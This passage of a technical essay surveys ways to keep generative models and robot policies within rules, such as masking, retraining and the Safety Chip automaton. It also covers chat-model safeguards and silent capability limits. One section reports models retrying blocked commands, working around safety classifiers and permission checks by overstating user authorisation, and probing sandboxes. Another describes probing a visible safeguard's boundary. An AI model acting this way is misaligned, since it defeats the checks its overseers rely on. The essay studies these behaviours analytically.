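The policy evidently gets much of the rule from text. The separate network's lead shrinks from 15.5 points to 4.7 on new rules, so part of that lead may come from fitting the training rules closely. But the policy had been trained to obey rules written as formulas, and it still broke about three in ten. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that reads such a rule for the first time. Formulas may also be harder to follow than plain English.

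Prompting also makes a mask less harmful. If no run gets stuck, masking misplaces at most $1-Z$ of the total probability, where $Z$ is the model's chance of complying without the mask. If a sentence in the prompt raises $Z$ from 0.4 to 0.98, that limit falls from 60 percentage points to 2. *GrammarRL* similarly reports that a grammar degrades a language model's answers most when the prompt is underspecified or the model is poor at following instructions.

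### Why allowed examples are not enough

The simplest way to train a rule into a generator is to remove every forbidden example from the training data. *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. The researchers trained a GFlowNet, a generator that learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward. Its outputs were cells of a square grid with high rewards near the four corners. The upper-left quadrant was forbidden, so they trained the model only on attempts that ended in allowed cells. It still gave the forbidden quadrant a noticeable share of the probability, because it extended the symmetry of the other three corners to the one missing from its training data.

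The remedy was to show the generator forbidden examples as well. For an allowed example with probability $P^+$ and forbidden ones with probabilities $P^-_j$, the extra training loss is

$$-\log \frac{P^+}{P^+ + \sum_j P^-_j}.$$

When one forbidden example is as likely as the allowed one, the loss is 0.69. Once the forbidden example is a hundred times less likely than the allowed one, the loss is 0.01 and has almost no further effect. In the grid experiment, this loss suppressed the forbidden quadrant.

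Huan and colleagues found the same weakness in a flow model that learned from data. The allowed set was two separate regions in the plane, and noise had moved about 4 per cent of the training points outside them. When the model was trained on all the points, 96.37 per cent of its outputs fell in the allowed regions. Discarding the forbidden points before training raised this only to 98.74 per cent. A flow model produces outputs by moving a continuous cloud of noise, so when the allowed regions are separate, some points tend to end up between them.

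### Training on the states that sampling reaches

Another argument for retraining applies to diffusion models. Correcting a sample during denoising can make it unlike the noisy real examples the network was trained on, and the network's predictions for such samples are unreliable. With fewer denoising steps, each correction must be larger. Moving a route point by one metre takes 2 centimetres per step over 50 steps, but 20 centimetres per step over 5 steps.

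Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models*, proposed in March to let the network practise with the correction switched on. Their method, MBM++, needs a loss $\ell$ that is zero on the allowed set and positive elsewhere. At each noise level $t$, it takes the original network's prediction of the finished sample and computes the gradient $g$ of $\ell$ at that prediction. A small new network feeds $g$ into the frozen original, and the software also subtracts a multiple of $g$ from the output:

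$$\hat x_0 = D(x_t, g) - \gamma(t)\,g.$$

Here $D$ is the original network with the new input, and $\gamma(t)$ grows without limit as the noise disappears. Training updates only the small network, using the ordinary denoising objective, so it can adapt the prediction to the correction that follows.

The test simulated ten balls bouncing in a box, where no ball may leave the box or overlap another. MBM++ cut the overlap rate from 38.12 to 0.01 per cent. MPGD, a guidance method that needs no training, cut it to 0.00 per cent, but its likelihood score, which measures how well the model still fits the data, fell from −21.7 to −27.1. With MBM++ the score fell only to −22.8. The case for training was weaker on real traffic data. For vehicles merging into a single lane, MBM++ reduced the off-road rate from 8.12 to 0.44 per cent and MPGD reduced it to 0.29 per cent, though MBM++ predicted the vehicles'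 positions slightly better.

In July the same group argued that MBM++ is still trained on the wrong samples. A real example with only a little noise almost satisfies the constraint, so $\ell$ is close to zero and the network learns little about correcting violations. During sampling, errors from the noisy early steps can persist into the late steps. When Liang and colleagues measured $\ell$ on noised real examples and on generated samples, the values were similar at high noise, but at low noise only the generated samples still had substantial violations.

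Their new method, IMCD, trains on complete runs of the sampler. It starts from pure noise, takes every denoising step, measures the violation in the finished sample $\tilde x_0$, and works back through all the steps to find out how each should change. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} + \kappa\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\tilde x_0)].$$

The first term keeps the model close to the data. The software sets $\kappa$ to keep the two terms about the same size. Otherwise the second would shrink as violations became rare. IMCD also learns how strongly to correct each sample, while MBM++ uses a fixed schedule.

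The table gives the July results for the bouncing balls, with 50 denoising steps. "Jump" is the largest movement between two frames, and "energy error" is the largest change in the balls' total energy, which should stay constant. Both use the paper's scale.

| | Overlap (%) | Outside the box (%) | Likelihood score | Jump | Energy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 39.82 | 6.01 | −21.7 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
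| MPGD | 0.00 | 0.00 | −27.0 | 8.6 | 29.7 |
| MBM++ | 0.00 | 0.00 | −22.8 | 10.3 | 41.1 |
| IMCD | 0.01 | 0.01 | −22.9 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| True simulation | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 2.8 | 0.3 |

MPGD and MBM++ kept the balls apart by making them jerk unrealistically, while IMCD's balls moved almost as smoothly as the unrestricted model's. This is good evidence that it matters which samples the network trains on, because MBM++ was also trained, yet its balls jerked even more than MPGD's. The comparison is unfair to MPGD, though, because the researchers left out the method's usual projection step, which returns each corrected sample to the learned distribution.

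On the traffic data, IMCD lowered the off-road rate from 9.03 to 0.30 per cent and eliminated collisions. MBM++ and MPGD lowered the off-road rate only to 3.73 and 3.78 per cent, though in the March paper they had reached 0.44 and 0.29 per cent on the same stretch of road. The July test's use of fewer denoising steps might explain the difference, since the July paper stresses that both kinds of correction work less well with few steps. If so, IMCD's large lead depends on sampling in few steps, and someone who can run more would gain little from the extra training.

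Retraining can also move a model's outputs far from its data. DPOK, a reinforcement-learning method in the same comparison, cut traffic collisions to 0.03 per cent but raised the average position error from 0.20 to 3.45.

### Training towards a chosen compliance rate

MBM++ and IMCD need a loss that shows in which direction a violation shrinks. Huan and colleagues' method, PDFM, published in October, needs only a test that returns yes or no. The user also chooses the compliance rate $b$. If $q$ is the distribution of the training data and $Q$ the share of it that is allowed, with $Q$ below $b$, the method looks for the distribution closest to $q$ that complies with probability $b$. The solution is

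$$p^*(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{b}{Q}\,q(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is allowed,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-b}{1-Q}\,q(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the household robot's training data contain the bedroom, corridor and balcony routes in proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $b = 0.99$, the bedroom gets 0.01, the corridor 0.7425 and the balcony 0.2475, so the corridor is still three times as likely as the balcony.

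PDFM approaches this solution by putting a price $\lambda$ on violations. It trains the model at the current price, generates samples to measure the compliance rate, and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(b - \text{compliance rate})\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The price rises while the model falls short of $b$ and drops once it exceeds it. A yes-or-no answer gives no direction for improvement, so a second network learns to predict from an unfinished sample whether the finished one will pass. The gradient of that prediction tells the generator which way to move. The predictor resembles SHIM's estimate of future validity, but PDFM uses it only during training.

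The hardest test required the model to generate patterns that obey the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic waves. A numerical solver checked each pattern and accepted it if the error was small enough. An ordinary flow model's patterns passed 14.19 per cent of the time, even though every training example was valid. PDFM reached 97.74 per cent, just under its target of 98. PCFM, which corrects samples during generation, reached only 6.03 per cent.

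In a second version of the test, only 39.47 per cent of the training examples were valid. Training on those alone left the model with too little data, and only 33.24 per cent of its outputs were valid. PDFM reached 90.48 per cent against a target of 90. These are the most convincing results for retraining, because the rule is complicated and the sampling-time method failed badly.

When the allowed set is simple, test-time correction still keeps outputs inside it more reliably. In a test with a 20-dimensional ball, projection kept every point inside and PDFM kept 99.755 per cent inside, though PDFM's points matched the target distribution more closely. Huan and colleagues prove that the compliance rate is at least $b$ minus an error that shrinks as the network gets more accurate. This bound applies to the average, so it does not guarantee that any particular output complies.

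### Training under the mask

*GrammarRL*, from September, uses a mask to enforce the constraints and trains the language model to give better answers under it. In the paper's example of how a mask can cause errors without this training, the model would otherwise write "great" or "huge", but the mask forbids both, and the model writes "real disaster" where "major success" was correct.

For each input, the model generates three random outputs and one from beam search, a method that keeps several promising partial outputs at once. The mask is on throughout, so all four are valid. A frozen copy of the original model then scores them in two ways, both without the mask:

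- The direct score is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input.
- The reverse score is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the output.

The direct score alone favours vague outputs that would suit almost any input. The reverse score favours outputs from which the input can be reconstructed. Training makes an output more likely if its combined score exceeds the average of the other three, so it needs no correct answers.

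Scoring outputs without the mask is important because masking inflates the probability of unlikely tokens, as it did with `matrix_power`. The unmasked score still penalizes outputs that contain such tokens.

The researchers tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language symbols, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. Training outperformed ordinary masked decoding in all nine combinations of model and task, by 9.8 points on average. On translation with the 8-billion-parameter model, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 61.1 to 75.4.

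Search at test time sometimes did better than training. In finding names, training raised the same model's score from 75.2 to 78.7, but beam search with the *untrained* model reached 85.7. With the smallest model, *GrammarRL* clearly beat two ten-sample weighting methods on translation but lost to one of them on classification. But it uses a single pass per answer, so a company that sends millions of requests through one grammar could recover the cost of training. The trained model is not trained to match the conditional target. The models tested were also small, and may benefit more from training than a current large model would.

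### Rules that arrive after training

Retraining doesn't help a robot whose owner declares the bedroom off-limits this afternoon, because each new rule requires another training run. The same is true of each new grammar in *GrammarRL*.

Wang and colleagues offer a partial answer by training a policy once on many rules and supplying the current rule as an input. The policy satisfied 82.0 per cent of rules with logical structures not seen in training, compared with 56.8 per cent for the policy that was never given the rule. Task success fell by less than two points. But all the rules compared the drone's coordinates with fixed numbers, so the result does not show that the policy could respect a new kind of restriction, such as keeping away from a person.

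Retraining for a new rule can be quick if the model already obeys a similar one. Kim and colleagues trained a language model to write the chemical formulas of molecules that chemists can make using a list of 105 reactions. They then cut the list to 32 and added other chemical restrictions. Compliance rose from 74.0 per cent to 88.3 per cent after only 100 more training steps. That rate may be acceptable in drug design, where a chemist reviews the candidates, but not for a rule about a bedroom door.

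With the original list, 94.5 per cent of the trained model's molecules complied, compared with 100 per cent from a generator that can only assemble molecules using the listed reactions. Compliance is usually lower when a constraint is learned than when it is built in. Liang and colleagues accept that some violations may remain with MBM++. Even PDFM's 99.755 per cent in the ball test can be too low for a machine that makes many plans a day.

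### Using both

Training and test-time restriction work well together because each reduces the other's main drawback. For the wave patterns, rejection sampling from the ordinary flow model would need about seven draws for each valid pattern, and with a limit of five draws it would return nothing 47 per cent of the time. After PDFM, it would need 1.02 draws on average and would fail five times in a row only a few times in a billion. Every pattern it returned would pass the solver's check, which PDFM alone cannot guarantee.

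Rejecting the few forbidden samples from the ideal PDFM solution also gives exactly the data distribution limited to the allowed set, because that solution keeps the relative probabilities of allowed outputs unchanged. A real network only approximates the ideal solution, and rejection cannot correct errors inside the allowed set.

The other methods are already combinations to some extent. MBM++ and IMCD both compute the constraint's gradient and correct the sample during generation, and *GrammarRL* keeps its mask. *GrammarRL* also suggests using its trained model inside a particle method, which would then need fewer samples because more of them would start in useful places.

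The household robot's manufacturer could train the policy to follow many kinds of spatial rule and use a filter to stop the robot from going through the bedroom door. If the trained policy usually chooses the corridor, the filter rarely has to act, and the robot spends less time in the unfamiliar positions where filtered policies tend to fail.

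## What a constrained model does when told to enter the forbidden region

In the earlier example, the restriction worked if the household robot fetched the cup from the kitchen by a route that avoided the bedroom. Now suppose a guest who doesn't know the rule tells the robot to fetch a book from the bedroom. No route lets the robot follow both the instruction and the rule.

Suppose a guest asks a robot to fetch a book from a bedroom it isn't allowed to enter. The robot could refuse and say why, or stop without a word. It could go to the bedroom doorway, the nearest allowed point, and wait there. It could fetch a second copy of the book from the living room, if there is one, or bring a magazine instead without mentioning the change. It could also go into the bedroom anyway. The robot's response depends on how the rule is enforced, and often nobody chose that response deliberately.

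### What each mechanism produces

Suppose, given this instruction, the unrestricted policy enters the bedroom with probability 0.98, picks up a magazine in the living room with probability 0.015 and stays where it is with probability 0.005. The conditional target then gives the magazine 0.75 and staying put 0.25, so an exact sampler will usually pick up the magazine. Keeping the model's relative probabilities is an advantage when the allowed set contains good ways to do the task, but here it contains only the policy's mistakes.

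The small total, $Z = 0.02$, could serve as a warning. With rejection sampling, the robot would need about 50 draws on average to find an allowed route, and with a limit of ten it would find none 82 per cent of the time. The software could then tell the guest about the conflict. A Markov chain that starts from a masked sample always has an allowed output to return, so it never produces an empty result that could trigger this warning.

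A language model can also respond with a refusal. If the allowed set includes refusals and the model gives them high probability, the conditional target consists mostly of refusals. A mask can rule out refusals, however. If a grammar permits only a JSON record containing a number, the model has to write a number even where it would otherwise have declined. Adding a "cannot answer" value to the grammar lets the model decline.

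When a mask restricts a robot's actions, the result depends on what the checker tests. If the checker removes only the step through the forbidden bedroom's door, the robot drives to the doorway and then draws from the remaining actions, so it waits or wanders. A stricter checker works backwards from the goal and permits only moves that leave the goal reachable. When the goal is in the bedroom, no move qualifies even at the start, so the software can report that the task is impossible before the robot moves.

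Projection may return a poor substitute, since it picks the nearest allowed point without accounting for the purpose of the instruction. For example, if the model is told to go to a book on the windowsill of a forbidden bedroom, the nearest allowed point may be outside in the garden.

A barrier filter slows the robot as it nears the door and effectively stops it just short of the boundary. The robot moves the same way in a deadlock, but here it should stop, and only an explanation of why it stopped is missing.

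A robot kept out of a forbidden region can carry out an instruction only if something outside the region also satisfies it. In the alarm-clock experiment, the FLaRe policy could not enter the bedroom and found a clock in the bathroom. This was a success if the user wanted any alarm clock, but if she wanted her own, the same movements meant that the robot had substituted a different clock without telling her.

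| Mechanism | Usual result when the goal is forbidden | Sign of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on the next step only | Waits or wanders at the boundary | None |
| Mask that tests whether the goal is reachable | No permitted first step | Clear, before the robot moves |
| Rejection sampling | A rare substitute, or no output | Clear, if the draws run out |
| Other exact samplers | A substitute, often one of the model's own mistakes | None, unless the software estimates $Z$ |
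| Projection | Nearest allowed point | A large correction |
| Barrier filter | Stops just short of the boundary | A large correction that persists |
| Soft guidance | Often ends inside the region | None |
| Rule in the prompt or in training | Refuses, or enters anyway | Clear only if the model refuses |

### How far a penalty moves the goal

Soft guidance can fail here even without any errors in its estimates. Put the goal at 0 on a line and forbid every point with $|x| < 1$. Let the cost of missing the goal be $x^2$, and add a penalty inside the region that grows with depth:

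$$J(x) = x^2 + \lambda\,(1-|x|)^2 \quad \text{for } |x| < 1.$$

For positive $x$, the derivative is $2x - 2\lambda(1-x)$, which is zero at

$$x = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 9$ the minimum is at 0.9, and with $\lambda = 99$ it is at 0.99. Both are still inside the forbidden region, whereas projection gives the boundary point, 1. At the boundary the penalty has zero slope, but the loss for missing the goal has a slope of 2, so moving slightly inside always lowers the total. For $\lambda = 9$ the total is 0.9 at the minimum and 1 at the boundary.

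An engineer can fix this by changing the penalty's shape. The penalty $\lambda(1-|x|)$ is equally steep all the way to the boundary, so with $\lambda \ge 2$ it puts the minimum at exactly 1. The engineer can also keep the squared penalty but apply it to a wider region. If the penalty starts at 1.2, the minimum for $\lambda = 9$ moves to $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$, which is outside the forbidden region.

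Both repairs depend on how strongly the goal attracts the sample. If the goal term doubles to $2x^2$, the straight penalty needs $\lambda \ge 4$, and the widened one puts the minimum at $1.2 \times 9/11 \approx 0.98$, which is back inside the forbidden region. In an image generator, the guidance scale for the prompt plays a similar role, so a user who raises it can weaken the restriction. Projection gives 1 regardless of the weight. A sampler also draws points around the minimum, so some samples fall inside the region even when the minimum is exactly on the boundary.

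### The Safety Chip

A robot that plans in words can be told why its plan breaks a rule, and then try again. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) compared this with the simpler method of putting the rules in the prompt. The tests used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the figures for prompting describe a model that is now very old.

Their program, Safety Chip, sits between the language model and the robot. A person writes each rule in English, and GPT-4 translates it into linear temporal logic. For example, "you have to turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book" becomes

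$$\neg\,\text{grabbed(book)}\;\; W \;\; \text{on(coffee machine)},$$

where $W$, the "weak until" operator, means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. An expert checks the formulas. The software then joins them with "and" and converts the result into a single automaton.

The language model proposes one action at a time. The software works out which facts the action would change and moves the automaton accordingly. An action passes if every change is legal and the new state still has a path to an accepting state. The model can finish only if the automaton is already in an accepting state.

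When an action would break a rule, the software removes it and GPT-4 writes an error message explaining which rule. The software adds the message to the prompt, and the planning model tries again. Yang and colleagues include the message because masking alone leaves the model's distribution unchanged, so its next proposal is likely to resemble the rejected one. Only the automaton decides which actions are allowed, which limits the damage if GPT-4's explanation is wrong.

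In one example, the task is to go to the toilet, but the rules require visiting the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The model first proposes the bathroom, then the living room after an error message, and then the bedroom after another. It then completes the route in the permitted order. A longer example has ten rules and a book to deliver. The model tries to finish once the book is on the shelf, but it still has to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. It does both and tries to finish again, but the software rejects the attempt because the robot went through the hallway and must therefore visit a statue.

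The main test used 20 tasks in the household simulator VirtualHome, with one to five rules at a time. Every task could be completed within its rules, and the prompt included a worked example showing the correct actions for the same task without the rules. In the Four Room test, the rules concerned only the order in which the robot visited rooms. The Mobile Manipulation test added rules about objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it. *Success* means the robot reached the goal, and *safety* means it never broke a rule, so a run can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

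| | Four Room: success | Four Room: safety | Manipulation: success | Manipulation: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Rules in the prompt, wording revised by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

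With the revised rules in its prompt, GPT-4 completed every Four Room task but broke a rule in 46 per cent of them, even though it could have obeyed. Clearer wording made little difference. When the formulas were checked, the chip removed all the violations and lowered the success rate by two percentage points. Without the check, it did worse because rules were mistranslated.

The perfect safety score mostly confirms that the system worked as designed. The simulator gave the software the true state of every object, and the experts had approved the formulas, so the automaton had little chance of missing a violation. The success rate is more informative because it shows that GPT-4 could usually turn an error message into a workable plan.

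The group then ran two tasks on Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot in a room with 23 objects and landmarks, gradually raising the number of rules to ten. They added a comparison with Code as Policies, in which the language model writes a program for the robot instead of choosing one action at a time.

| | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 53% | 55% |
| Rules in the prompt | 98% | 34% |
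| Safety Chip | 98% | 100% |

With fewer than five rules, the prompted planner was safe in 75 per cent of runs and Code as Policies in 70 per cent. With more than five, the prompted planner was safe in none and Code as Policies in 40 per cent. The prompted planner's success rate stayed high throughout, so it was still reaching the goal in runs where it broke the rules.

In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. Both comparison systems tried to complete the task anyway and broke the rules. Only the system with the Safety Chip aborted without entering a forbidden state. Three tests with a 2023 model can't show how often a current model would enter a forbidden state, but they do show how the mechanisms differ. The chip keeps the robot out whatever the language model outputs.

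The automaton represents only the rules, so it can reject every action that would reach the goal without showing that the task is impossible. If the instruction is also a logical formula, the software can combine it with the rules and search for a sequence of actions that satisfies both. Finding none proves that the instruction conflicts with the rules. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2013), which describes a system that explains to users why a robot cannot carry out a task. They accept instructions in ordinary English without this check because logic cannot express everything that people ask for.

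### What newer models do after a block

The 2025 agents in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* also broke rules when they had no guardrail, so prompts seem to have remained less reliable than external checks after GPT-4. But those agents used software tools, so the study does not repeat the robot experiment.

More capable models may also look for a way around a block. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of this for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. The test begins just after an automatic reviewer denies one of the agent's actions. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak configuration to bypass the reviewer. According to OpenAI, Astra never tried to get around the reviewer.

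Another company test used the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark, some of them impossible, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra did so in none. The model's own developer ran these simulations, so they are better evidence that Astra has improved than that it always respects a block.

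Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of real use inside the company detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It did this to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. Anthropic also found that when a task is impossible without leaving the sandbox, the isolated environment a model runs in, models sometimes look for weaknesses in it.

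An error message that explains why a plan was blocked can help the model find a permitted plan, as it did for the Safety Chip, but it can also help the model find a gap in the rule. The explanation is safe to give only if the check that follows does not depend on the model's cooperation.

### Asking a human

If software cannot find an allowed plan, it can ask a person to decide. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for table-top tasks that does this. A small model selects the rules that apply to the scene from a written collection, and GPT-5.5 writes a plan. A vision-language model then checks the plan against the scene and the selected rules. The robot executes the plan only if it passes. Otherwise, the vision-language model corrects the list of rules and the planner tries again. After three failed checks,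 the software calls for human help.

When something in the surroundings causes the problem, the loop often finds another plan. When told to put a ball into a brush pot, the robot first moved a nearby bottle out of the way. When told to put a roll of tape on a shelf, it first cleared away a pair of scissors. If the goal itself is forbidden, every plan should fail, and the call for help is the intended outcome.

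But this inspector makes mistakes, unlike the Safety Chip's automaton. On 390 inspections in unfamiliar scenes, three versions of it were right 90.0, 96.7 and 97.7 per cent of the time. If these error rates held for unsafe plans and the errors were independent, then over three attempts at an impossible task, an unsafe plan would get past the best version about 7 per cent of the time and past the worst about 27 per cent. Allowing fewer attempts would reduce this risk but send more solvable tasks to a human.

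Wu and colleagues do not report how often the planner needed a person's help. In a run of 50 scenes, 16 ended with a plan that passed inspection and that a human reviewer then judged safe and complete. The other 34 include scenes where no plan passed and scenes where the inspector approved a bad one, so the number of calls for help could be anywhere from 0 to 34. The method is practical if a person gets one call in 50 tasks, but if they have to answer most of the time, it saves little work over writing the plans by hand.

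The software also needs a rule for when nobody answers. In its developer documentation for cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends denying unauthorised actions, pausing ambiguous or high-risk ones for human approval, and *failing closed* if review is unavailable, which means treating the lack of an answer as a no. The robot at the bedroom door can simply wait, but a robot carrying a hot pan when its permission runs out also needs a safe place to put the pan down.

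### One model, different safeguards

Developers of chat models face the same conflict whenever a user asks for something the model can do but should not. The clearest case of restriction at test time is a pair of models in Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is available to the public, while Mythos has looser safeguards in some fields and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Because the two models have identical weights, any difference in what they will do for a user must come from the software around the weights.

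For cybersecurity, that software works in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to hacking to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. The probe takes less compute than the classifier, so running it first means the classifier only has to check a small part of the traffic.

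When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, most interfaces send it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. On the others, a hard block ends the conversation. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's hacking tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The older model is less capable of causing harm but also somewhat less well behaved, so Anthropic measured small regressions on several behaviour scores when fallback was on.

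In its launch post for the previous version, Fable 5, Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. It promised to tell users about every fallback and said that under 5 per cent of sessions triggered a safeguard. A smaller share lost an answer to a false alarm, because some of the triggers were correct. The 5 per cent figure is also an average over all users, and people who work in a restricted field will trigger the safeguards far more often.

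Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless topics and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut biology fallbacks, in which a query goes to another model, by about 85 per cent. If the new boundary is right, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were requests that Fable 5 should have answered, such as questions about lab results. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, to Claude Opus 5 as of the update.

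Most of these false alarms seem to come from the classifiers rather than the model's own training. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics when Anthropic tested it. Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers still block some harmless work as a deliberate safety margin, less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Claude Opus 5's.

GPT-6 Astra relies more on its weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training that makes the model refuse harmful requests more reliably and lets it apply a stricter boundary to users the company has flagged as high risk. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model did not refuse the other 8.5 per cent, OpenAI adds further layers at test time, including classifiers that read the conversation or the activations and monitors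 that check the model's reasoning and actions.

What the user receives depends on which layer acts and where. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version will review and patch code but declines to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates an attack. If a monitor flags an agent as possibly exceeding its authority, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review the action, while a task running through the programming interface (API) stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security, but *Path to Astra* gives no rate. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help patching a vulnerability and is refused because the model misclassifies the request as an attack.

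### Refusing openly or substituting silently

If a request was about building frontier AI models, Fable 5's system card also allowed Anthropic to weaken the answer without telling the user. Users might therefore have mistaken a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best work. This safeguard's methods included altered prompts and steering vectors, so it was soft guidance in a commercial product. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

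Researchers and policy experts objected within hours. Some, such as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, were angry about losing access without being told. Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, because the company could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. A day after the launch, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API users would also get a reason, according to Fortune (2026). This answered Lambert's complaint but not Howard's. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category of restriction.

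Willison (2026) also quotes the company's reasons for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so the company could ship it quickly with very few false alarms. This argument is partly convincing, because an attacker who sees every block can reword a request until it passes. If 20 small changes lead from a forbidden request to a harmless one, the attacker can find the boundary in about five attempts by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Without a visible block, the attacker has to judge from each answer whether the system has weakened it.

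But a skilled attacker can often judge that, for instance by running the code. An honest, unsuspecting user may never check, so hiding the safeguard can hurt that user more. Visible safeguards can also withstand extensive probing. Anthropic reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for Fable 5's visible classifiers, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

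The harm from a silent substitution depends largely on whether the recipient can notice it. The guest who asks for a book and gets a magazine sees the swap at once and can ask again, but a researcher who gets a subtly worse training script may spend weeks on it and then conclude that the idea was bad. People who know the system might do this also have to doubt its good answers, because they can't tell which answers were weakened.

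A system can tell the user that a restriction applied and which model wrote the answer without revealing the classifier's criteria. For a chat model, this seems better than either a bare refusal or a hidden substitute, provided the fallback model is safe to use for the request. A company can, however, deploy the safeguard before the notice is ready. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says that its coding tool may reroute suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2, including harmless ones that its detectors mistake for attacks. A forum post about the launch of that safeguard, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes the company as still planning to add notifications.

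Showing users when a restriction applies also helps the developer correct its boundary. A biologist who sees that a question about a blood test went to a weaker model can report the mistake. If the system secretly weakened the answer instead, neither of them might learn that the classifier was wrong.

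## What compliance costs the rest of the instruction

Even when the household robot can fetch the cup without entering the bedroom, the rule often makes it worse at the task as well as lengthening its walk, because the restriction pushes it into movements it has practised less or never learned.

### Measuring both at once

Suppose a restricted robot stays out of the bedroom in 90 per cent of runs and delivers the cup in 80 per cent. The share of runs in which it does both could be anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent. For a compliance rate $c$ and a success rate $s$, the joint rate $J$ satisfies

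$$\max(0,\; c+s-1) \;\le\; J \;\le\; \min(c, s).$$

The joint rate, the share of runs that both comply and succeed, is lowest if no run has both a violation and a failure, and highest if every violation happens in a run that also fails. This range widens as the compliance and success rates fall towards 50 per cent. If both are 60 per cent, the joint rate could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, so an evaluation has to measure it directly.

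Comparing methods by a single joint rate can still mislead. Most methods have an adjustable strength, such as a penalty weight, safety margin or guidance scale, and one method may look better only because its designers chose a gentler setting. A fair comparison varies the strength and plots the joint rate against the compliance rate, starting from the unrestricted model at strength zero.

### Steering a frozen robot policy

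Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, reported joint rates for a closely related problem. They kept a trained policy frozen and let a person steer it by clicking on an object in a camera image, sketching a path or pushing the arm by hand. The person expresses a wish rather than a prohibition, but the trade-off is similar because imposing that wish at test time may stop the policy from doing what it learned, such as avoiding walls and completing its movements.

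For a click or a sketch, the software computes the distance $\xi$ between a plan and the user's input. The study compared six ways of sampling:

- Random sampling ignores the user and serves as the baseline.
- Output perturbation replaces the start of the plan with the user's correction and lets the policy continue from there.
- Post-hoc ranking draws a batch of plans and picks the one with the smallest $\xi$.
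- Biased initialisation starts denoising from a noisy copy of the user's input.
- Guided diffusion adds the gradient of $\xi$ to each denoising step.
- Stochastic sampling also adds the gradient, but repeats the step several times at each noise level.

In the first test, a diffusion policy had learned to wander through a maze without collisions. The researchers placed it at 100 random positions and gave it a sketch at each one. Some of the sketches cut through walls. The policy generated 32 plans per sketch.

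| Method | Distance from sketch, closest plan | Distance from sketch, average plan | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Post-hoc ranking | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Biased initialisation | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

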